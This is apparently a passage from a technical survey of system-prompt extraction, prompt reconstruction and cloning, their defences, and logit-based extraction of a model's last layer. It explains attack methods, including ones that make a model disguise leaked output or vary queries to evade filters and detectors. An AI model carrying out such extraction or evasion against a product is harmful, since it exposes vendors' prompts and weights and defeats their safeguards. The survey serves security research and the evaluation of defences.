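The first extraction fails the strictest test because of one extra word, which is why some researchers also accept a reply that contains the whole prompt. The second reverses the refund rule but has 92% overlap, which passes the 90% threshold that Zhang and colleagues used. The third states the rule correctly, but its overlap is no higher than the fourth's, which contains nothing about trains or refunds.

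Li and colleagues show the same problem with a real calculation. They compared two rewrites with an original instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A reversed version, which told the agent to refuse each step, scored 84 out of 100 on a standard measure of word overlap, while an accurate restatement in a different format scored 27. A measure based on meaning also gave the reversed version a higher score, 97 to 87. They propose counting important terms instead, but this could miss a reversal too, since a rule and its opposite contain mostly the same terms.

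Average similarity can also make a weak attack look strong. In the Poe experiment, one set of handwritten queries recovered the exact prompt for only 2% of the applications, but the average semantic similarity between its output and the real prompts was 0.75.

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Calculating these scores requires the true prompt, which a real attacker doesn't have. Because language models readily invent plausible prompts, attackers usually extract the prompt several times and check whether the results agree. This assumes that a model would invent a different prompt each time.

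Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to make this judgement by estimating how much of the true prompt an extraction contained. They trained it on 16,000 extractions, each presented with other extractions of the same prompt. When its confidence was above 90%, it was right over 90% of the time on most of the models tested, and about 80% of the time on Alpaca-7B. Every test case had a hidden prompt, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a model without one.

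Agreement is good evidence only if invented prompts rarely agree. Suppose an attacker thinks an extraction has a 50% chance of being real, and real extractions agree 95% of the time. Agreement raises that chance to about 90% if invented extractions agree 10% of the time, but to only about 54% if they agree 80% of the time.

The second case may be closer to the truth for general-purpose models, which have learned in training to describe themselves in a standard way. When asked about their instructions, many will say that they try to be helpful, honest and harmless, whatever their prompt contains. This is the main problem with the 100% success rate that Zheng and colleagues report for 41 models. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts had an average similarity of at least 0.7. With a threshold of 0.85, the success rate falls to 46%. By their own classification, only 2%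 of the extractions were word for word, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and generic guidelines.

Some of these models may not have had a hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter, which passes queries on to many vendors' APIs, and the developer using an API normally writes the system prompt. The researchers don't establish which vendors had added hidden text, and they report no control test on a model with an empty prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 initially described its principles but denied having a document it could quote. The researchers questioned it further and then counted it as a success.

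Eleven of the 41 models gave the wrong developer. Step3's responses identified it as a DeepSeek model under three techniques and an OpenAI model under a fourth. Only one technique produced the right answer, which is the Chinese company StepFun. Zheng and colleagues think such mistakes come from training on other companies' outputs, which is plausible. If so, these models were at least partly repeating what they learned in training rather than a prompt. Step3 still passed the test, with an average score of 0.77.

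The method does work on some targets with real prompts. The agent's extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt that its developer, xAI, had published. Its version of one prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 0.94 against text that others had recovered from the installed software. An attacker without such a reference can look for details that a model couldn't have guessed, such as today's date or the name of an internal tool. The attacker can also test the application's behaviour. If the extracted prompt limits refunds to 40 euros, the attacker can ask for 50, and a refusal would confirm the rule but not its wording.

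### Instructions, filters and detectors

The easiest defence to add is an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Das and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of all three of their attacks on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to zero. It was much less effective on Gemma 2, a small open model, where attacks still succeeded 65% to 75% of the time. Their figures for this defence need some caution because, for each open model and dataset, they report exactly the same success rate for all three attacks, which is unlikely if each was measured separately.

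Zheng and colleagues found a much smaller effect on four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A short instruction reduced average similarity to the true prompt by 6%, from 0.72 to 0.68, though it rose slightly on Claude. A long instruction that described all their attack techniques reduced the average by 18%, to 0.59.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Das and colleagues count only extractions with a similarity of 0.9 or more, so a defence that lowered every extraction from 0.95 to 0.85 would cut their success rate from 100% to zero. The same change would lower the average similarity by just over 10%. The second experiment may also understate the defences, because Zheng and colleagues built its prompts from the identities and guidelines they had extracted from the models earlier. A model that kept its prompt secret could still get a fairly high similarity score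 by describing itself in the usual way, so a similarity of 0.59 doesn't prove that it leaked anything.

Developers can also rewrite the whole prompt to make its confidentiality rules more explicit. Sahu and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite prompts this way, then repeated their test with the configuration-file format. The leak rate fell from 61% to 4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 96% to 63% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 89% to 54% on a small Llama 3 model.

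An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Zhang and colleagues tested one that returned an empty reply whenever any five consecutive words matched the prompt. The filter doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but it can miss a translation or close paraphrase because it matches only the prompt's original wording.

AdvGuard, from Nayan and colleagues, instead looks for signs of an attack in the user's queries. It gives each query a risk score and blocks the obvious attempts. It also links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, so repeated rewordings of one request form a cluster. When a cluster has at least 30 queries and is unusually large or tightly linked, a second classifier examines the pattern of links and decides whether to block the session.

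Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against PLeak and LeakAgent, which uses reinforcement learning to improve its queries. Without a defence, these attacks recovered the exact prompt from four open models 73% to 95% of the time. AdvGuard reduced this to at most 1%. PromptKeeper, which replaces suspicious replies with ones generated from a dummy prompt, did about as well, but it needs access to the protected prompt and the model's probabilities.

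AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of innocent queries, depending on the test. One query in ten was an attack in these tests, but attacks are probably much rarer in ordinary use. If one query in 10,000 were an attack, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would mean about 340 innocent queries flagged for every attack. The cluster analysis also can't help against an attacker who needs only one or two queries, so the first stage has to catch those. All the test queries were in English, so the tests don't show how well AdvGuard recognises attacks in other languages.

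### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A test with a fixed set of attacks gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. A real attacker can choose any attack, including one designed after learning how the defence works, and so may achieve far more.

Zhang and colleagues' five-word filter cut the original attack's success rate to 0% on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and one open model. They then changed the attack to make the model disguise its output in a way they could reverse, and tested this version on three open models. On the largest, Llama 2 70B, it succeeded 68% to 80% of the time, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca-7B it almost never worked, apparently because the model was too weak to follow the disguising instructions. This suggests that output filters may become less effective as models become more capable.

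Das and colleagues got their near-zero results for GPT-4.1 with the same three query designs they had used without a defence. The results show that the defences stop those queries, but not whether they would stop an attacker who sees the refusals and tries something else, as Zheng and colleagues' agent does.

Nayan and colleagues used a harder test, since LeakAgent and PLeak could respond to AdvGuard's refusals, but neither attack was designed to evade AdvGuard. An attacker who knew that AdvGuard groups similar queries could make each query look unrelated to the last. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge this and argue, reasonably, that disguising queries would make extraction slower and more expensive, but they didn't measure by how much.

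### Whether prompts should be secret

Many developers see their prompts as property. Hui and colleagues found that the developers of 3,945 of 7,165 applications on Poe (55%) had chosen to hide their prompts. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company that builds a product on someone else's model may contribute little besides the prompt, so a competitor who obtains it can reproduce most of the product. The competitor would also need to know which model the product uses, but the prompt can help identify it. When Zhang and colleagues ran extracted prompts on six candidate models and compared the answers with the application's, they identified the right model 72% of the time. Some companies have gone to court over their prompts, including OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search tool.

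OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists system prompt leakage among its ten main risks for applications built on language models in 2025. Sahu and colleagues cite the entry as a reason to protect prompts better. But OWASP advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. It tells them to keep passwords and access keys out of the prompt and enforce permissions in separate software. If developers follow this advice, an attacker who extracts the prompt learns how the application works but gains no new access.

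The programmer Simon Willison goes further and thinks that protecting prompts isn't worth the effort. Willison (2024), *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, is a short post about a method that reconstructs prompts from ordinary answers. In it, he compares prompts to the HTML and JavaScript that a website sends to a visitor's browser. Developers can make that code harder to read, but they should expect determined people to read it. The comparison is almost literal for some products, such as Claude Code, whose prompts were recoverable from the software that users install on their own computers.

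A prompt can be valuable to a competitor and still be hard to hide, just as a website's code can. The evidence that prompts can't be kept secret is strongest for short prompts on older models with no defences. It is weaker for long prompts in applications that filter their replies and watch for repeated attempts, where an attacker may recover the general content but not the exact text. That may be enough for a company that only wants to protect its wording, but not for one that wants to hide a rule in the prompt.

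Some vendors have published prompts themselves. xAI put Grok's on GitHub in 2025. Anthropic's Amanda Askell posted the prompt for Claude 3 in March 2024, and in 2025 the company was still publishing the default prompt for at least one product. Publication lets users see the rules a chatbot is supposed to follow, though the published text may not be the version in use. Zhang and colleagues extracted Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt nine days after the date on the public version, and it lacked three of the public version's sentences and had one new one. They got the same result in several languages and concluded that Anthropic had probably updated the prompt, but they could not confirm it.

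## Reconstructing a system prompt from ordinary answers

An attacker can infer what a system prompt contains from the model's ordinary answers, because developers write prompts to change those answers. Suppose a cooking assistant calls every user "chef" and gives all quantities in grams. After reading a few of its recipes, a competitor could write a prompt that produces both behaviors, though probably not in the same words as the original.

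How much an answer reveals about the system prompt depends on the question. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, wrote three system prompts for each of several sets of test questions: an original, a paraphrase, and one for a different task in the same field. On average, the choice of prompt explained 24% of the variation in how similar the answers were. It explained 43% on school mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning, but under 2% on a general-knowledge exam where most questions have one standard answer.

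### Training a model to work backwards

Collin Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) developed output2prompt, which Willison was writing about when he compared prompts to a website's code. They trained a model to reconstruct prompts from another language model's answers. Output2prompt needs only the text of those answers, unlike an earlier method of this kind, which needed the probabilities of possible next tokens.

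Training requires many prompts whose text is known. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov took the names and descriptions of about 26,000 custom chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store and had GPT-3.5 write a system prompt of around 200 tokens for each. They then ran GPT-3.5 with each prompt and made four harmless requests, asking it to describe itself, suggest questions a user could ask it, list situations where it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT. Each request was for 16 short items, which gave 64 answers per prompt.

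The inversion model is a small language model, T5, with 222 million parameters. Training adjusts its parameters θ to increase

p(S | r₁, r₂, … , r₆₄ ; θ)

which is the probability of the true prompt S given the 64 answers. Reading all the answers as one text would be expensive, because the model would compare every token with every other. With n answers of l tokens each, that means about (nl)² comparisons. output2prompt encodes each answer separately, which takes only nl², a 64-fold saving here. Training took four hours on one data-centre graphics card.

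To attack a product, the attacker makes the same four requests and gives the replies to the trained model.

| Test prompts | Similarity in meaning (of 100) | Phrase overlap (of 100) | Judged likely to behave alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts like those in training | 98.1 | 36.8 | 99% |
| Real prompts from the GPT Store | 89.9 | 6.4 | 66% |
| Public prompts that assign the model a role | 83.9 | 2.1 | 77% |

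For the last column, GPT-4o read each pair of prompts and predicted whether they would produce similar answers. The similarity scores also overstate how much of the prompt was recovered. Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, ran output2prompt against a Llama model using real GPT Store prompts and got an average similarity of 90.9. When they removed the system prompt, the score was still 83.0, presumably because the inversion model always writes a chatbot description in the style it learned. Missing text also barely lowers the score. For synthetic prompts averaging 433 tokens, output2prompt's reconstructions were less than half as long but still scored 97.4.

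output2prompt recovered only part of the prompt for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The reconstruction included the assistant's name, its role and many of its tasks, such as explaining code and generating tests, but omitted the rules to keep answers short and impersonal and to write a plan in pseudocode before any code. None of the four requests asks for code, so the pseudocode rule had little chance to affect an answer. The reconstruction also added a claim about Copilot's training that was not in the prompt.

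The attacker doesn't need to know which model the target uses. An inversion model trained only on GPT-3.5's answers scored 97.2 on answers from GPT-4 and 97.9 on answers from Llama 3 70B, although phrase overlap fell from 37 to 20 on GPT-4. These tests used synthetic prompts, so transfer to real products may be worse.

Later methods need less preparation or assume a stronger attacker. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) describes a method that needs five answers and no training. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who has the underlying model's weights, which is realistic when a product runs on an open-weight model.

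### Prompt cloning

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Prompt Elements*, don't try to recover the original text at all. In prompt cloning, the attacker looks for a new prompt Ŝ that makes a model respond as the target does:

f̂(Ŝ, Q) ≈ f(S, Q) for any user query Q

Here f is the target's model and f̂ is the attacker's, which may be a different one.

The researchers began with 170 public prompts and used a language model to break them into parts. The same elements kept recurring, such as a role, a tone, a goal, a series of steps and some constraints. For each element, they wrote harmless questions likely to bring it out. For example, a user might tell a cheerful baking assistant that it is fun to chat with and ask how it manages that, and the assistant will describe its tone. The attack splits the replies into sentences, groups those with nearly the same meaning and keeps the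 longest in each group. These sentences form the first clone's system prompt. A language model then compares the clone's answers with the target's and suggests edits to the prompt, and the attack keeps an edit only if it makes the answers more similar.

All the target prompts told the model to keep its instructions secret. On 282 test questions, the median similarity to the target's answers was 0.683 for a model with no system prompt, 0.743 for the first clone and 0.762 for the edited clone. Qian and colleagues' headline figure of 85% uses the closest match among several sampled answers, and a model with no system prompt scores 76% on that measure.

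The original prompt gets a score of 1, although two answers from the same prompt usually differ. With that score, the edited clone closes about a quarter of the gap between no prompt and the original. If two answers from the original prompt would score 0.9 against each other, the clone closes a little over a third.

The clone transferred well to another company's model. Qian and colleagues ran it on Qwen-Plus and compared the answers with those of the original application on GPT-4o. The median similarity was 0.637 with the clone, 0.622 with the original prompt and 0.593 with no prompt. The difference between the clone and the original prompt is small, but the clone may have an advantage because it is built from GPT-4o's answers, so it spells out habits that GPT-4o adds by itself and Qwen-Plus doesn't.

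Cloning works best on an application with one fixed prompt. About a third of the 1,014 open-source projects that Qian and colleagues examined were of this kind. Cloning fails when several agents work on a task and the user sees only the final result.

A competitor can't tell from similarity scores whether a clone would do the same job. Hua, Xu and Li tested this on tasks with a right answer in *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction* (2026). They attacked agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and data that an agent loads for one kind of task. Their attack guesses the type of rule from the skill's public description, sends ordinary tasks and writes a program that reproduces the answers. It then looks for inputs on which the program and the skill give different answers, and uses the skill's answers to correct the program.

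With 162 queries per skill, the programs gave the right answer 75% of the time on average across 21 skills, compared with 25% for programs written from the description alone. One skill calculated total pay by multiplying base salary by 1.30 to cover benefits and taxes, then adding equity. The attacker's first guess left out the multiplier and was always wrong, but the program written after querying was always right. Successful copies shared only 35% to 59% of their tokens with the original skill.

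### What ten answers can reveal

Suppose a coffee machine company has a support assistant with four hidden rules. A competitor asks it ten ordinary questions: four about faults, two about replacing a machine and four about making coffee.

| Hidden rule | What the ten answers contain | What the competitor can infer |
|---|---|---|
| End every answer by offering a call-back | The offer, ten times | The rule, though not its wording |
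| Suggest descaling before any repair | Descaling first in all four answers about faults | Probably the rule, unless the model would say this anyway |
| Replace machines less than 90 days old for free | Yes for a 20-day-old machine, no for a 200-day-old one | A limit somewhere between 20 and 200 days |
| Show trade prices if the customer types HERON | No trace | Nothing |

The competitor can find the 90-day limit by asking about a machine halfway between the two known cases and repeating, which takes at most eight more questions. But they will discover the HERON rule only if one of their questions happens to contain the code.

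Bayes' theorem expresses the difference exactly. Let S₁ be a prompt with a certain rule and S₀ the same prompt without it. If each question starts a new conversation, the attacker's odds that the rule exists change as follows:

odds after = odds before × ∏ᵢ P(rᵢ | S₁, Qᵢ) / P(rᵢ | S₀, Qᵢ)

If the model would suggest descaling first half the time even without the rule, each answer about a fault that does so doubles the odds that the prompt contains the rule, and four of them multiply the odds by 16. If it would offer a call-back in only one answer in 20 without a rule to do so, ten offers multiply the odds of that rule by about ten trillion. For the HERON rule, every ratio is 1, so the odds don't change.

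A rule that affects every answer is hard to hide, because each answer gives the attacker more evidence of it. An attacker generally can't infer a rule from answers it didn't affect, however many they collect. They might still guess the rule, get the model to repeat it, or, if the vendor caches prompts, learn about it from response times.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a history assistant that becomes a technology forecaster when the user types "CHANGE", a case like the HERON rule. If no query included that keyword, output2prompt would recover only the history instructions.

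More often, a rule stays hidden only because the attacker asked the wrong questions or too few. One skill that Hua and colleagues attacked used numerical cut-offs to recognise suspicious network traffic. None of the automatic queries fell close to a cut-off, and the copy scored 50%, no better than a trivial guess. Queries designed by hand to sweep across the cut-offs raised the score to at least 96%. Another skill contained a table with 230 entries. The 24 queries covered only three of them, and the copy got every test case wrong.

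### Replacing answers that leak

PromptKeeper, from Jiang and colleagues, checks each answer for traces of the system prompt before the user sees it. It starts from the average logprob of the answer's n tokens, given the prompt S and the query Q:

M = (1/n) Σₜ log P(rₜ | S, Q, r₁, … , rₜ₋₁)

An answer that owes a lot to the prompt should be more probable given the prompt, so its M should be higher. In advance, the vendor measures M for many answers generated with the prompt and many generated without it, and fits a probability distribution to each group. PromptKeeper then calculates how likely the new answer's M is under each distribution and takes the ratio:

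Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M)

Suppose M is usually about −0.4 for answers written with the prompt and −0.9 for those written without it. An answer with an M of −0.45 would have a high ratio and count as a leak, while one with −0.95 would pass. The vendor sets the cut-off so that only a chosen share of leaking answers pass (5% in the main tests).

When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it generates a new answer from a dummy prompt of similar length that contains only general instructions, because refusing to answer would itself reveal information. Jiang and colleagues demonstrated this with an email assistant whose prompt set a limit of 100 words. The attacker repeatedly told the model to state a limit, using a different number each time. A version of the defence that blocked detected leaks returned nothing only for guesses near 100, which revealed the limit. With replacement answers, the model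 repeated every guess, so the attacker learned nothing.

Against direct requests for the prompt, PromptKeeper reduced average similarity on Llama from 91.0 to 73.1, about the same as with no prompt. It was less effective against output2prompt, where the average fell from 90.9 to 85.0. A model with no prompt scored 83.0, so the defence removed about three-quarters of the attacker's advantage. On a Mistral model it removed about 60%. Although the average fell, the best single reconstruction on Llama still scored 95.4 with the defence, compared with 96.3 without it.

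The drawback is that a replacement answer doesn't use the developer's prompt. If the coffee company's assistant recommends descaling and PromptKeeper flags the answer as a leak, the customer gets what a general chatbot would say instead. The vendor can let more answers through, but they will reveal more of the prompt.

It is unclear how often PromptKeeper would replace replies in normal use. Jiang and colleagues modelled leaking answers on the model's replies to real-world queries, so a 5% setting should replace about 95% of such replies. That is hard to reconcile with their finding, based on GPT-4's grading, that the answers still followed the prompt closely. Because PromptKeeper relies on token probabilities, a company that builds on someone else's closed model often can't run it.

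### Protecting the wording or the function

A model's refusal to repeat its prompt protects the wording, but attackers can still reproduce what the prompt does from the model's ordinary answers. Hua and colleagues tested their attack against filters meant to stop disclosure. The input filter blocked only 4 of 5,508 queries, because the rest were ordinary tasks. The output filter withheld 398 answers, but 319 came from one skill whose normal answers quote its own text. For 18 of the 21 skills, the copies made with the filters on were at least as accurate as those made without them.

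Keeping a system prompt secret can still protect a phrase the company doesn't want quoted or a rule that ordinary users rarely trigger, but it does little to protect a tone, procedure or pricing formula whose effects customers see every day. A vendor could limit the number of queries, but in one of Hua and colleagues' tests the copies were already 64% accurate after 42 queries per skill, and a limit that low would also restrict paying customers. Qian and colleagues suggest making answers more random, which would make the product less consistent.

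A vendor can also look for copies after the fact. Chen and colleagues propose sending the same 25 or more questions to the original product and the suspected copy, then checking whether the answers are more alike than they would be if the prompts were unrelated. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.876 when both products used the same model and 0.725 when they used different ones. The copied prompts they tested were paraphrases of the original, so the test might do worse on a prompt reconstructed from answers. A thief who knows about the test can also interfere with it. On one set of short-answer questions, adding an instruction to write formally to the copy's prompt cut the score from 0.978 to 0.547.

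## Computing a model's last layer from token probabilities

A customer who can see token probabilities as well as text can calculate some facts about a model. Two groups showed this independently in early 2024. Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, the first time anyone had taken precise parameters from a production language model. Finlayson and colleagues used the same property of the output to estimate the hidden dimension of a third model and to tell models apart. OpenAI and Google have since changed the API features that both groups relied on, so the attacks no longer work as published.

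Carlini and colleagues had found the method by 2020 but saw no interesting use for it. In October 2023 they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT.

### Counting the dimensions of the output

Because z = Wh, every logit vector is a weighted sum of the d columns of W, and the entries of the hidden vector h are the weights. The table shows an example for an invented model with four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2.

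| Token | Row of W | Logits for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Logits for prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Logits for prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An attacker with access to full logits sees only the last three columns. The third column of logits equals the second minus the first, so it adds no new information. Further prompts won't add any either, because any h is a weighted sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1). The attacker can therefore conclude that the hidden dimension is 2 without seeing W or h.

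The number of independent columns in a matrix is its rank. If Q holds the logit vectors from n prompts side by side, then Q = WH, where H holds the n hidden vectors. A product of two matrices can't have a higher rank than either of them, so

rank(Q) ≤ d

The two sides are equal if W and H both have rank d. Carlini and colleagues argue that this is very likely once the attacker has sent at least d varied prompts, and they found that it held for all the larger models they tested.

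Real logits contain rounding errors, which make every column look slightly independent of the others. The researchers therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that splits a matrix into separate directions and gives the size of each one, called its singular value. These values are large for directions that come from the model and tiny for those that come from rounding. The hidden dimension is the number of values before the sudden drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, there was no drop with 1,024 or 1,536 prompts. With more than 2,048 prompts, the drop appeared almost exactly at 2,048. On five of the six open models tested, the answer was exact or off by one. Storing LLaMA 7B's weights less precisely, in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, made no difference.

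An attacker who wants only the hidden dimension d needs the logits of slightly more than d tokens, not the whole vocabulary, because deleting rows from Q almost never changes its rank as long as more than d rows remain.

Logprobs determine the logits only up to a constant, which differs from prompt to prompt and could add one false dimension. Finlayson and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting each vector's average logprob from its entries.

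### Recovering logits with a bias

In 2023, OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Together, these features were enough to recover every logit.

Let R be the likeliest token after some prompt, and let i be a token too unlikely to appear in the list. The attacker adds a bias B to token i, large enough to bring it into the top five. If N′ is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits after the change, the API returns these two logprobs:

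y_R = z_R − log N′

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − log N′

The attacker doesn't know N′, but it cancels when they subtract the second equation from the first:

z_R − zᵢ = y_R − yᵢ + B

The formula in Carlini and colleagues' paper has −B here, which appears to be a misprint. The equivalent formula in Finlayson and colleagues' paper has the right sign.

In the invented model, token 3 is the most likely token after prompt 1, with a logit of 3, and token 4 has a logit of 0. With a bias of 10 on token 4, the API would return log probabilities of about −7.0014 for token 3 and −0.0014 for token 4. The formula gives −7.0014 + 0.0014 + 10 = 3, which matches the true difference between the two logits.

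R takes one of the five places in the list, so each call reveals four new logits. The attacker repeats this for the other tokens, then for other prompts. Carlini and colleagues also found a way to cover several prompts in one call. They set the biases to make the model repeat one token, and the API returned a new list of logprobs after each repetition. Each repetition lengthened the text, so each list could be treated as the result for a new prompt.

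A vendor might respond by returning only the top logprob and allowing only a bias of −1. Carlini and colleagues showed that this would not be enough. Suppose token t has probability p, and N is the sum of the exponentials before any bias. Lowering t's logit by 1 divides its share of the sum, pN, by e, so the new sum is

N′ = N − pN + pN/e = N(1 − (1 − 1/e)p)

The top token's own logit hasn't changed, so its logprob rises slightly, from y to y′, because the sum is smaller:

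y − y′ = log(1 − (1 − 1/e)p)

Solving for p gives

p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

If p = 0.1, the sum shrinks to 0.9368 of its former size and the top logprob rises by 0.0653. Putting 0.9368 back into the formula gives (1 − 0.9368) / 0.6321 = 0.1, so the attacker learns the token's probability even though the token never appeared in any reply.

This method is much less precise. A token with a probability of one in a million would change the top logprob by only 0.0000006, which rounding can easily hide.

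Without logprobs, the attacker can still use binary search to find the bias at which a token overtakes the most likely one. Carlini and colleagues made this search faster by biasing many tokens at once. The token the model then picks must have a higher biased logit than all the others, so a single reply narrows the range of possible biases for many tokens.

| What the API returns | Calls per logit | Precision of the recovered logits |
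|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs | 0.25 | 23 bits |
| Top logprob only | 1 | 6 bits |
| No logprobs, searching one token at a time | 10 | 7 bits |
| No logprobs, searching many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18 bits |

Six bits means an error of roughly one part in 70, and 23 bits one part in eight million. Judging by the last row, the estimated number of calls for an attack without logprobs also seems to need revising. Finlayson and colleagues estimated 800,000 calls for a vocabulary of 100,000, or eight per token. Repeated halving would take about 27 calls per token to reach the precision they assume, or 2.7 million in total. The faster search would take about 370,000 calls in total, at a somewhat lower precision.

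### Why an attacker can't recover W exactly

The logit vectors also reveal W, but in different coordinates. In the invented model, the attacker could use the logits for the first two prompts as the columns of a stolen matrix, W̃. Its rows are (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). These differ from the rows of W, but W̃ = WG, where G is the 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors, (1, 2) and (3, 1). The stolen matrix can therefore produce every output that W can. For example, multiplying W̃ by (−1, 1) gives the same logits for prompt 3 as multiplying W by (2, −1).

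For real models, Carlini and colleagues built W̃ from the singular value decomposition, which is more accurate than using raw columns, but the result again differs from W by an unknown d × d matrix.

More queries can't identify G. For any invertible matrix S,

Wh = (WS⁻¹)(Sh)

so a model that ended in WS⁻¹, and whose earlier layers produced Sh instead of h, would give identical answers to every prompt. Carlini and colleagues proved that such a twin exists for all the common transformer designs.

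Most of these designs narrow the choice of S by rescaling the hidden vector to a standard length just before the last multiplication, so S can only be a rotation or a reflection. In principle, an attacker could use this to recover W up to a rotation by solving a system of linear equations with d(d + 1)/2 unknowns. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, the system would have 8.4 million unknowns and about 70 trillion coefficients. The researchers got this to work on a small model but knew no efficient way to do it on a large one.

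W is also a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's parameters. The unknown matrix G has 67 million entries, so about a quarter of the information in W is still missing. The method can't recover the previous layer because the steps in between are not linear.

### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five of OpenAI's models.

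| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct. It asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5, and they agreed. OpenAI had not previously confirmed the sizes of the other three models either, but the researchers considered them harmless to publish because OpenAI had deprecated those models, meaning it no longer recommended them and planned to retire them. Outsiders already had guesses about the sizes of OpenAI's models, such as those Leo Gao made in 2021 by comparing the models' benchmark scores with those of published models.

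The paper's table of results shows that the researchers extracted W only from ada and babbage, although the paper says elsewhere that both the dimension attack and the full extraction of W worked on all five models. For the other three, they estimated the cost but did not extract W, in order to protect the weights. The widely quoted $2,000 for GPT-3.5's last layer is one of these estimates, and it applies to the cheaper of the two versions.

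The extracted matrices for ada and babbage were very accurate. With the best-fitting G, the typical error per entry was below 0.0007, compared with about 0.02 between an open model's real weights and random ones.

Rate limits would have been a bigger obstacle than money. Finding ada's dimension took up to 2 million queries, or about a day and a half at 1,000 queries a minute. Extracting its W took up to 20 million, or about two weeks at the same rate. Extracting W from GPT-3.5 could have taken up to 400 million, or about nine months.

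Carlini and colleagues also used the logits to determine that ada and babbage rescale the last hidden vector with LayerNorm rather than RMSNorm, the other common method. LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's average, which removes one dimension, and RMSNorm does not. Most LayerNorm models then add a fixed vector that hides the loss. The researchers cancelled this fixed vector by subtracting the average output over all prompts, and the rank fell by one for both models, as expected with LayerNorm. They couldn't run the test on GPT-3.5 because they had already deleted its data for security.

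Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues think that knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. But the hidden dimension does give a rough idea of a model's total size, and Carlini and colleagues suggest that knowing the last layer might make other attacks easier.

### A public estimate for GPT-3.5

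Finlayson and colleagues, who had made no agreement with OpenAI, published an estimate of about 4,096 for the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo. They tested a slightly later version of the model than Carlini and colleagues did.

At first, the API gave the researchers different answers to the same query, perhaps because OpenAI was running copies of the model on different hardware. They recognised each copy by the gap between its top two logprobs, which stayed the same when they biased other tokens. Checking this gap used up another place in the list of logprobs the API returned, which made the attack slower. They collected nearly 6,000 output vectors for less than $1,000.

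The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues treat this as an overestimate of the hidden dimension, since faulty outputs can add dimensions but not remove them. They chose 4,096 because hidden dimensions are traditionally powers of two. About 500 corrupted vectors would explain the difference.

This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. The hidden dimensions of Babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656) are not powers of two. The number 4,608 (36 × 128) lies inside the measured range and would also be a natural design choice. OpenAI confirmed the figure Carlini and colleagues found for their version, but nobody has published it.

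The researchers also inferred that GPT-3.5 used about 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. This estimate depends on their guess of 4,096 being right. The total number of parameters could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, as Gemini 2.5 is.

### Recognising a model from one output

Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in what customers could learn about vendors. They call the set of all outputs a model can produce its *image*. Anyone who collects d independent outputs can describe the whole image and test whether any other output belongs to it.

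In the invented model, the logit of token 3 is always the sum of the logits of tokens 1 and 2, and the logit of token 4 is always twice the logit of token 1, minus the logit of token 2. The output (2, 2, 4, 2) fits both rules, so it could have come from this model, but (2, 2, 5, 2) could not because it breaks the first rule. A model with a different W would follow different rules. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, there are more than 95,000 such rules, so an output from another model has almost no chance of satisfying them all.

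The researchers tested this on Pythia 70M, an open model whose developers had released copies saved at many points during training. They took a single output from one copy and checked it against the images of several copies. The output fitted only the copy that had produced it and none of the others, including those saved just before and after. The test requires scores for the whole vocabulary, but not the prompt.

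A customer could use this to monitor a vendor. If the logits change but the image stays the same, the vendor has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the image changes too, the vendor has changed W. An auditor could also catch a company selling access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, even if the company used a hidden prompt to rename the model. A matching image would be strong evidence, but a mismatch would prove little, because even slight retraining can change the image.

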